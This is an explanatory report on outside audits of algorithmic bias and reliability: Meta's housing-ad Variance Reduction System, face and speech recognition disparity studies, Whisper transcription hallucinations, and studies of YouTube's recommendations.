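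The parties agreed on targets in January 2023, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced them. Each target sets a minimum *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. For example, 81% of ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a variance by race of 10% or less, while the other 19% can exceed that limit by any amount. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions do not count.

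The VRS corrects only the skew that ad delivery adds to the audience an advertiser has chosen. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience is mostly white, and the VRS is designed to keep the actual audience that way. Other rules have to address skewed targeting. Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, describes one such rule, a minimum radius around any location that an advertiser of housing, jobs or financial products selects.

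### What Guidehouse could and could not check

The settlement required an independent reviewer to confirm every four months that Meta had met the targets. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and paid it, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, covers January to April of that year. An October report of the same name by Guidehouse covers May to August. They give these results for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

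| Share of housing ads within the limit | Target | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every time, sometimes narrowly. Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions in the last four months of 2023 were within the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

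Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly for every target in both 2024 reports. Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to a table from Meta that gave the number of impressions by group for each ad. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but if Meta had miscounted the impressions, both calculations would have contained the same mistake.

Guidehouse could not get the more detailed data behind the table, so it created artificial data to test how Meta's process behaved. While looking into the test results, Meta discovered that its software had sometimes drawn too small a sample of eligible users, and it replaced the faulty part in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of its calculations because the advertisers had selected a second category, such as credit. When Guidehouse recalculated with those ads included, Meta still met the targets.

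The reviewer, Guidehouse, could ask for any information it thought necessary to verify that Meta had met the targets, and a judge would settle disputes. But verifying the targets was its only task, so it did not address other questions. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, received no information on what the ads cost, and had little ability to verify the impression counts independently. They also cite a 2023 article by AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, that noted gaps in the reports and called for audits entirely independent of Meta.

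The U.S. Department of Justice's web page about the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The settlement called for reports until its term ended, but the department last updated the page in January 2025.

### The 2025 evaluation

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, ran the first test of the VRS that did not depend on Meta's figures. They bought each ad twice, once with the system and once without. Meta switches the VRS on when an advertiser declares that an ad is about housing, so the researchers simply declared one copy as housing and left the other undeclared. They could not use real housing ads for this, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those. They used ads for other things:

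- a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women;
- golf, which they expected it to show mostly to white men;
- two universities, since earlier research had found bias in education ads;
- an insurance product and a financial product.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so for the race tests the researchers arranged the lists to make a viewer's location indicate their race. Six ads, tested separately for race and gender on three audiences, made 36 paired experiments.

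Without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 experiments. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender left less to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 experiments without the VRS. The experiments used ads that Meta had not chosen, and they confirm that the VRS reduced racial variance.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. They could not see the true eligible ratio, because it depends on Meta's records of who saw which ads. They estimated it by averaging the delivery of all their VRS ads, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. Ads tend to be close to their own average, so the test partly assumes that the system works. The test could still have failed, because if the VRS had done nothing, the hair and golf ads should have gone to very different audiences, far from any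 common average. With the VRS on, all 18 ended up near the average.

The copies also ran on separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may have differed between the two audiences, but each experiment ran three times, so this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

With the VRS on, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Meta passed this cost of compliance on to advertisers, who cannot see the adjustments to their bids.

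The researchers also tested whether job and credit ads got the same treatment, since Meta had extended the VRS to them voluntarily. They ran the hair product ad on three audiences and declared it as each category in turn:

| How they declared the ad | Share shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance stayed above 10% for the credit and employment versions. The test was small, with one ad tested on three audiences, and the system may do better with other ads. Still, the result is consistent with the settlement, which set targets only for housing. Meta has not said what standard it applies to credit and employment ads. Because its commitment on job ads included no numerical target, outsiders can't say Meta has failed to meet it.

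Upturn and the law firm Gupta Wessler have tried to use employment law to close this gap. They represent Real Women in Trucking, a group that asked the US employment regulator to investigate Meta for gender and age discrimination in job ads.

### Three objections to the terms

Imana and colleagues also criticized what the government had agreed to measure, arguing that Meta could meet every target without giving more people a fair chance to see an ad.

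One problem is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender receives 100 impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is then zero, even though only one woman has seen the ad. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

Meta may also choose which ads miss the limit. An ad with a thousand impressions counts the same toward the target as an ad with a million. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 19% of ads allowed to miss the 10% limit for race would account for about 19% of those impressions if chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the largest ads.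 Under the stricter 5% limit, exempting the largest ads could leave 90.3% of all impressions outside the guarantee.

These figures assume that spending on housing ads is about as uneven as spending on political ads. They show only what the terms allow, and there is no evidence that Meta spared its big advertisers. Guidehouse could have checked whether it did, because Meta's table gave it the impressions and variance for every ad above the minimum. The researchers recommend that the reviewer make this check and that regulators set separate targets for small and large advertisers.

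The last objection concerns "leveling down", or making groups equal by taking from the better-off group without giving to anyone else. The settlement does not prevent total impressions from falling. In four of the six experiments with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it under the VRS. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it without a corresponding gain for the other. If Black and white users both see fewer housing listings, the measured gap in access can close without helping anyone find a home.

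*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a plain-language guide based on the same research, adds that the system covers only race and gender. The Fair Housing Act also protects other groups, such as people with disabilities. A system that checks race and gender separately could also miss an ad that few Black women see.

In 2022, Roy Austin Jr., then Meta's vice president of civil rights, called the VRS a "novel use of machine learning technology" and stressed that Meta would apply it to job and credit ads without being required to. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* reproduces his statement from the system's launch, which said that it built on the company's longstanding efforts against discrimination. Meta is not known to have replied to the 2025 evaluation.

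The higher cost may also have been avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried splitting an ad's budget between demographic groups and buying each group's share separately. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did, cost less, and let the advertiser see where the money went. Meta could split budgets this way itself, but US advertisers cannot easily do so for housing ads because, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes, platforms no longer let them choose an audience by demographic traits. This restriction stops landlords from excluding Black tenants, but it also stops them from setting aside money to reach Black tenants.

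### The end of court oversight

The court's supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the judge approved the settlement. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department is known to have announced an extension, a final report or a change to the system. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, describes the VRS as still operating, but it predates the deadline by a month.

The settlement's requirements bound Meta only during its term. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS for housing ads, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies. The department gave up the claims it had in 2022 and promised not to bring a related lawsuit while the agreement lasted, but this promise expired too, so the government could sue over later conduct.

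An outsider could check whether the system still works. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser, and they published their data. At $20 an ad, all 36 pairs would have cost at most $1,440 to run. Nobody is known to have repeated the test since the oversight was due to end.

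## Face and speech recognition, 2017–2026

Face and speech recognition software is easier to test and retest than Meta's ad delivery, which researchers had to test by buying ads and working out who had seen them. Companies sell recognition software as an online service, so an auditor can submit the same photographs or recordings a year later and compare both sets of results with the correct answers.

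### Gender Shades

In the spring of 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which runs Face++. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research by the time the paper came out, so the audit of Microsoft's product was not entirely an outside one.

The standard collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. A program could misclassify all of those women and still be right about 95% of the time.

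Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations near the lighter or darker end of the range of skin color. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the three darkest "darker". They classified faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries, and people within one category can look very different. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark.

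| Share misclassified, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, so a company that published only that figure would have hidden the problem.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the parliament published consistent, high-resolution portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The pattern was the same, and every South African whom Microsoft's software misclassified was a darker-skinned woman. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photographs, so the researchers did not conclude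 that skin color itself caused the errors.

### Disclosure and the re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru used coordinated disclosure, privately notifying the three companies before publishing. On December 19, 2017, they sent each company the paper with the company names removed. The companies had about seven weeks to respond before *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, on February 9, 2018. Buolamwini presented the results at a conference on February 24, together with IBM's results for its updated software.

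IBM released a new version 66 days after the paper went out, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini sent the same portraits to the new versions on August 21, 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first study had covered. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best.

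| Company | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 | Darker women misclassified, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.52% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 16.97% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 | 22.50% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | 31.37% |

Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Outsiders then measured the improvement and confirmed both fixes, although IBM's left a large gap between groups. Overall error also fell at all three audited companies, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the gains did not come from making results worse for other groups.

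The three companies may have improved for reasons other than being named in the first study. Companies update this kind of software routinely. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have improved just as fast from a worse start. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the re-audit does not prove that the first audit caused the changes. It does show that companies could make large improvements within months.

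The companies could also have tuned their software to the test. The researchers had not shared their collection, but the portraits were on public websites and the paper explained how to gather them. IBM assembled its own version. Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing practices, which should also help with other faces, but the re-audit reused the original portraits and so could not test this.

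IBM's version of the test gave an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 16.97%. The rates differed because IBM counted only the answers that its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. In a hypothetical test of 100 women, the software might get 17 wrong overall but only two wrong among the 60 answers it scored above 99%. The error rate would be 3.3% by IBM's method and 17% by the auditors'. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people but often much lower for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would discard more answers about the group with the most errors. IBM's figure is useful to customers who also discard uncertain answers, but it would mislead those who use every answer.

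### Amazon's dispute with its auditors

Amazon had already argued with the ACLU about confidence thresholds. In July 2018, the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of color made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches.

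The ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold, which accepted any match rated at 80% confidence or more. Amazon objected that it recommended 95% for police work, and soon raised its recommendation to 99%. Amazon said it had repeated the search at 99% against a much larger set of photographs and got no false matches. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also misses some true ones. But Amazon did not require police to use a threshold stricter than the default. Gizmodo reported in January 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, set no threshold.

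Amazon also disputed the 2018 re-audit when it appeared in January 2019. It argued that guessing a person's gender is facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which compares one face with others to identify the person. It added that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that its own test of a newer one had found no significant difference between ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that the researchers had tested what customers were using at the time, and that a company with such large errors in one face product had reason to check its others. In an open letter that spring, dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

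Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender does not measure how often Rekognition would match the wrong suspect. But there was good reason to worry about matching too. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the study could not show whether it had the same problem.

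### The 2020 withdrawals

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general face recognition, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a law regulating it. The audits had given critics evidence, which Amazon shareholders and Senator Kamala Harris cited in letters, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause of these decisions.

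These promises had limits. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but it covers only police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024, the government technology news site FedScoop found that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing the pause and pointed out that Rekognition has many uses besides comparing faces. IBM won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that included face matching, and maintained that it still sold no general-purpose face recognition. Microsoft wrote its ban into its terms of service, and in 2024 extended the ban to police use of OpenAI's models on its cloud. None of the three companies gave outsiders a way to check that it was keeping its promise, and doubtful cases came to light through government records and journalists.

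The withdrawals also ended the series of tests, because nobody can now repeat Gender Shades on Microsoft's or IBM's product. IBM had already withdrawn its service when Microsoft stopped offering gender guesses to new customers in 2022 and to existing ones in 2023.

### Speech recognition for Black and white speakers

Two years after Gender Shades, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) compared transcription software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The study used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers in North Carolina, Washington, DC, and upstate New York, and with 42 white speakers in California. It took 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, totaling 19.8 hours.

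They scored each transcript by its word error rate, which compares it with one made by a human expert:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "he went to the old store" and the software writes "he want to the store", it has substituted one word and missed another, so the rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

The average word error rate across the five companies was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. Black men had the highest average of any group, at 0.41. The researchers suggested that a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless. By that standard, the software failed on 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

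Speech software of that period combined an acoustic model, which turns sound into likely words, with a language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow others. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers tested three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. On average, the Black speakers' words were easier for these models to predict, although the models did worse on some features of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". Vocabulary did not explain the gap either, since the software's word lists included at least 98% of the words each group used.

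The researchers then found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The words were identical, so only the sound could make a difference:

| Word error rate on identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
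| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

This points to the acoustic models, and the researchers thought the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers.

The study's main weakness is that the Black and white speakers came from different parts of the country, so some of the gap could reflect region. The North Carolina interviews, which had the highest error rates, were also older and recorded on cassette tape. However, error rates rose with the number of African American English features in a snippet. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the software did nearly as well as it did in California.

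Google told The Verge that it had worked on recognizing variations of speech for several years and would continue (*Personal voice assistants struggle with black voices, new study shows*, 2020). IBM said that it "continues to develop, improve, and advance" its speech products. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft did not immediately reply. An article in Communications of the ACM later credited Amazon with a statement about fairness, but the statement opens with the same words that The Verge had quoted from Google, so it is unclear whether Amazon ever answered. In these statements, no company disputed the finding or promised a change that an outsider could measure. The researchers advised groups that contacted them about adjusting their systems, according to *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, a case study of the project.

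Later tests found that the problem persisted, but they used other recordings and mostly other software, so they cannot show how much any of the five products improved. *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between nurses and patients at home, found that two Amazon services and OpenAI's Whisper all transcribed white patients more accurately than Black patients. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models, and Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all of them, even the most accurate, which got fewer than 5% of words wrong overall. One older model had the smallest relative gap between groups, but only because it did badly for everyone, with an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers.

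In the broadest comparison over time, Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of English speech. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that they found the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

The pattern within groups is less consistent. The 2020 study found the most errors for Black men, but *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a later comparison of four US dialects in which software did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. A company that focused on the group with the worst result in 2020 might therefore have missed others.

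### Whisper and words nobody said

OpenAI released Whisper, its transcription model, in September 2022. It was more accurate than many rivals, but it sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had spoken, an error researchers call hallucination. The problem is hard to see in word error rates, which count each word of an invented sentence about a crime the same as a harmless slip.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's paid Whisper service. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. The researchers transcribed every recording twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they used a program to find transcripts that differed and then checked those by hand. This method misses invented text that was the same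 in both runs.

The audit found that Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested. In one, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a description of softened butter in a mixing bowl. About 38% of the invented passages were potentially harmful. Some described violence, others added false names, relationships or illnesses, and others imitated online videos with phrases such as "Thank you for watching!"

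Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Long pauses seem to explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of the length of recordings from people with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in recordings with a larger share of silence or noise.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings again in December 2023, and Whisper still invented text in 12 of them. Some improvement was likely even if the software hadn't changed, because they had chosen recordings that had failed before and the failures were partly random. But the published counts imply that 125 of the 187 had failed in both April and May, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the drop to 12. They thought the likely cause was updates to Whisper in late November. The drop is good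 evidence of a partial fix in the paid service, though nobody outside OpenAI could tell which change was responsible.

OpenAI responded publicly in October 2024, when the Associated Press reported on Whisper's use in hospitals. One of the two reporters, Hilke Schellmann, had also co-written the study. OpenAI said that it appreciated the findings, was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations, and used feedback in its updates. It had already advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Yet a Whisper-based medical transcription tool from the company Nabla had transcribed about 7 million doctor visits. The tool deleted the original audio, so nobody could later compare a transcript with what the patient had said.

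*Careless Whisper* found no comparable invented text when it ran the same 187 recordings through software from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. That comparison was biased against Whisper, because the recordings were ones on which Whisper had failed. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, made a fairer comparison by running 6,185 recordings through all six services. They confirmed invented text from Whisper in 56 recordings, 53 of them from people with aphasia, and found none from the other five services. But they collected the transcripts in October 2023, before the updates, so the version of Whisper they describe was nearly three years old when the paper was published in June 2026.

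More recent tests of Whisper mostly use audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3, a version OpenAI released in November 2023, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the output often consisted of fillers, subtitle-style phrases or animal noises. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues got text from the same version for 86.88% of their clips. These results show that the weakness remained in a version people can download and run themselves. The two figures come from different sounds, so they do not show that Whisper got worse,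 and neither is the share of ordinary conversations in which Whisper invents text.

One version of Whisper had 4.2 million downloads in one month in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Updates to OpenAI's paid service do not reach downloaded copies. Developers also train new models on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can pass on the defect.

Because OpenAI published the Whisper model, outsiders could look for the cause of its invented text and try to fix it. Aparin and colleagues found signals inside the model that accompany invented text. Adjusting them cut the rate on their clips from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with another method, which left accuracy on speech unchanged. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced new transcription models that it said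 hallucinated less, but it did not release them for download, so outsiders cannot examine or repair them in the same way.

Other companies' models also have the problem, though in 2023 it seemed confined to OpenAI's. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested models from Alibaba and ByteDance, including one the researchers had trained further, on files that contained only noise. The models wrote text for 25% to 36% of these files.

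## Recommendations on YouTube and Twitter, 2018–2026

Auditors of YouTube have disagreed with each other almost as much as with the company. Unlike face recognition, video recommendation has no correct answers to test against, and YouTube's suggestions vary by viewer and from day to day.

### Early tests of YouTube

A few weeks after the 2016 US election, Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, published an analysis of the videos YouTube had recommended on the eve of the vote. More than 80% favored Donald Trump, whether the starting search was "Trump" or "Clinton", according to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). Chaslot also tested other subjects, and 90% of the videos recommended after a search on whether the earth is flat or round supported a flat earth, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube recommends alternative facts* (2017).

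When *The Guardian* reported on Chaslot's work in February 2018, YouTube said it strongly disagreed with the method, the data and the conclusions. It later objected that Chaslot's program used a browser that wasn't logged in, while most real recommendations are personalized. It also objected that the program counted every recommended video equally, although people rarely click the ones far down the list.

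These criticisms were fair, but only YouTube had the data to show how much they mattered. In August 2019 it told *The New York Times* that its internal figures contradicted research on its influence in Brazil, but declined to share the figures. Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* lists 22 replies of this kind from 2018 to 2021. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, was a critic with a stake in the dispute because it had given Chaslot a fellowship.

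### The change to "borderline" recommendations

On January 24, 2019, BuzzFeed described how YouTube's recommendations led viewers to conspiracy theories. YouTube announced a change the next day, as Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next*. The timing suggests press coverage affected the announcement, though YouTube had probably already been working on the change.

YouTube promised to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures. It left the videos on the site, where people could still find them by searching. To identify them, it had up to nine people rate each video in a sample, then trained software on the ratings.

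In June 2019, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% drop, but this figure counts watch time instead of views and covers only recommendations from channels that the viewer doesn't subscribe to. It compares four weeks in September and October with January. YouTube did not publish a list of the videos it counted as borderline, so nobody outside the company could redo the calculation.

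Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, came closest to checking it. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and saved the first 20 recommendations beside it. They trained software to recognize conspiracy videos from the transcript, description and comments. When they checked the results by hand, 78% of the videos the software flagged were conspiracy videos, and it had caught 86% of the conspiracy videos in the test.

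At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations led to conspiracy videos. The share fell to a low of about 3% in early June 2019, which is mostly consistent with YouTube's figures. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside widely watched videos, the share rose again from May 2019. By the end of the study, it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

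The starting date also makes YouTube's figure look more impressive. YouTube measured the drop from January 2019, just after what Faddoul and colleagues call a "conspiracy boom", so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

The change was also uneven. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. The researchers found few recommendations for videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, which YouTube had given as examples in its announcement, but many more for videos about prophecies, aliens and QAnon.

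This is good evidence that YouTube partly fixed the recommendations it gave to people who weren't logged in. Faddoul and colleagues couldn't say whether personalized recommendations had improved at the same rate. YouTube answered *The New York Times* by repeating the 70% figure and saying it had made more than 30 changes in a year.

### Did YouTube radicalize its viewers?

For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of podcasters and academics who discuss controversial subjects, the more provocative "Alt-lite", and the white supremacist "Alt-right". They then tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on the two milder groups. About 12% of those still commenting in 2018 had commented on Alt-right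 videos, compared with about 4% of people who had started with ordinary media channels.

The researchers could tell from comments that people moved toward the Alt-right, but not why. To examine the role of recommendations, they collected more than two million of them between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed five in a row. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer found an Alt-right channel about one time in 25 when following YouTube's suggestions of related channels, and about one time in 2,000 when following its suggested videos.

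YouTube again said it strongly disagreed with the method, data and conclusions, using nearly the same words it had used about Chaslot. It added that the study did not reflect its recent changes. This was partly right. Many of the comments predated 2019, but the recommendations all came from after January's announcement. The researchers said they could not make bold claims about the algorithm because they had studied a short period and recommendations without personalization.

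*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, analyzed the browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News, mostly from mainstream sources, made up 11% of what they watched on YouTube. The study found little evidence that YouTube drove people to more radical political videos.

### Why sock puppets and real users disagree

A browsing history records the videos a person watched but not the recommendations they ignored, so it can miss bad recommendations. It also mixes YouTube's influence with the viewer's own taste. A sock puppet account avoids both problems, but it may not behave like any real viewer.

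The result also depends on how researchers train the sock puppets. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that audits using accounts with no history underestimate the problem, because YouTube's recommendations respond to what an account has watched. Its researchers trained 100,000 sock puppets on political videos and found that YouTube recommended increasingly radical videos, especially to right-leaning accounts.

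Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, pointed out that this does not show the algorithm made anyone's viewing more extreme. To show that, an auditor has to know what the same person would have watched without it. They took the histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many who watched far-right videos, and gave each history to four automated accounts. All four watched the same 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 that the real person had chosen, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule, such as always taking the top suggestion. The researchers calculated:

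user preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the recommended path

If the person's next videos averaged 0.15 on a scale where zero is the center, and the recommended ones averaged 0.10, the preference would be 0.05. This means the person watched more partisan videos than the algorithm would have recommended. The average preference was positive under all three rules and was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. When an account switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

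Both findings can be true because the two studies compared YouTube's recommendations with different things. YouTube may recommend more right-wing videos to an account with a right-wing history than to a new account, and still recommend milder videos than the account's owner would pick.

The second study treats the real person's path as a measure of preference, but that person had used YouTube for months or years and may have picked up some of those preferences from earlier recommendations. Some of the 60 videos may also have been recommendations that the person clicked.

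Smaller design choices also matter. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024), Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand trained sock puppets on 32 videos, either fringe or mainstream, then started each from a fringe or mainstream video. The starting video influenced the recommendations much more than the 32 training videos did, so two teams could train identical accounts and reach opposite conclusions by starting from different videos.

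In 2020, researchers at New York University recruited about 530 real people through Facebook ads, rather than inventing users, and used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to them during a set task. For about 3% of them, the recommendations became narrower and more extreme, which the team defined as a rabbit hole. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* summarizes the wider result as a "(very) mild" echo chamber and a slight pull to the right for users on average. A volunteer sample this small is likely to miss the few people who watch extreme videos most. YouTube did not comment on the study when The Markup asked.

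These studies can't show whether the 2019 change worked for logged-in users, because that would require a record of personalized recommendations from before January 2019, and no outsider is known to have collected a usable one. Hosseinmardi's first panel goes back to 2016 but shows only what people watched. Faddoul and colleagues had three months of earlier recommendations, but none were personalized. The counterfactual bots used histories from 2021 and 2022, so their mild results could mean either that YouTube had fixed the algorithm or that it had never been as bad as critics thought. New audits can't recover the old recommendations, but YouTube could release its own records from the time.

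### Mozilla's volunteers and the "not interested" button

For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla offered a browser extension that let people report videos they wished they hadn't watched. More than 37,000 people installed it, and volunteers in 91 countries reported 3,362 videos. YouTube had recommended 71% of those videos.

That percentage means little by itself because recommendations accounted for about 70% of all viewing on YouTube. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is a more useful comparison. Reports were also 60% more frequent in countries where English is not the main language, which fits with YouTube having introduced its changes in English-speaking countries first. Volunteers chose what to report, so the study can't show how often ordinary viewers had the same experience. YouTube replied that borderline videos reached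 through recommendations made up well under 1% of viewing.

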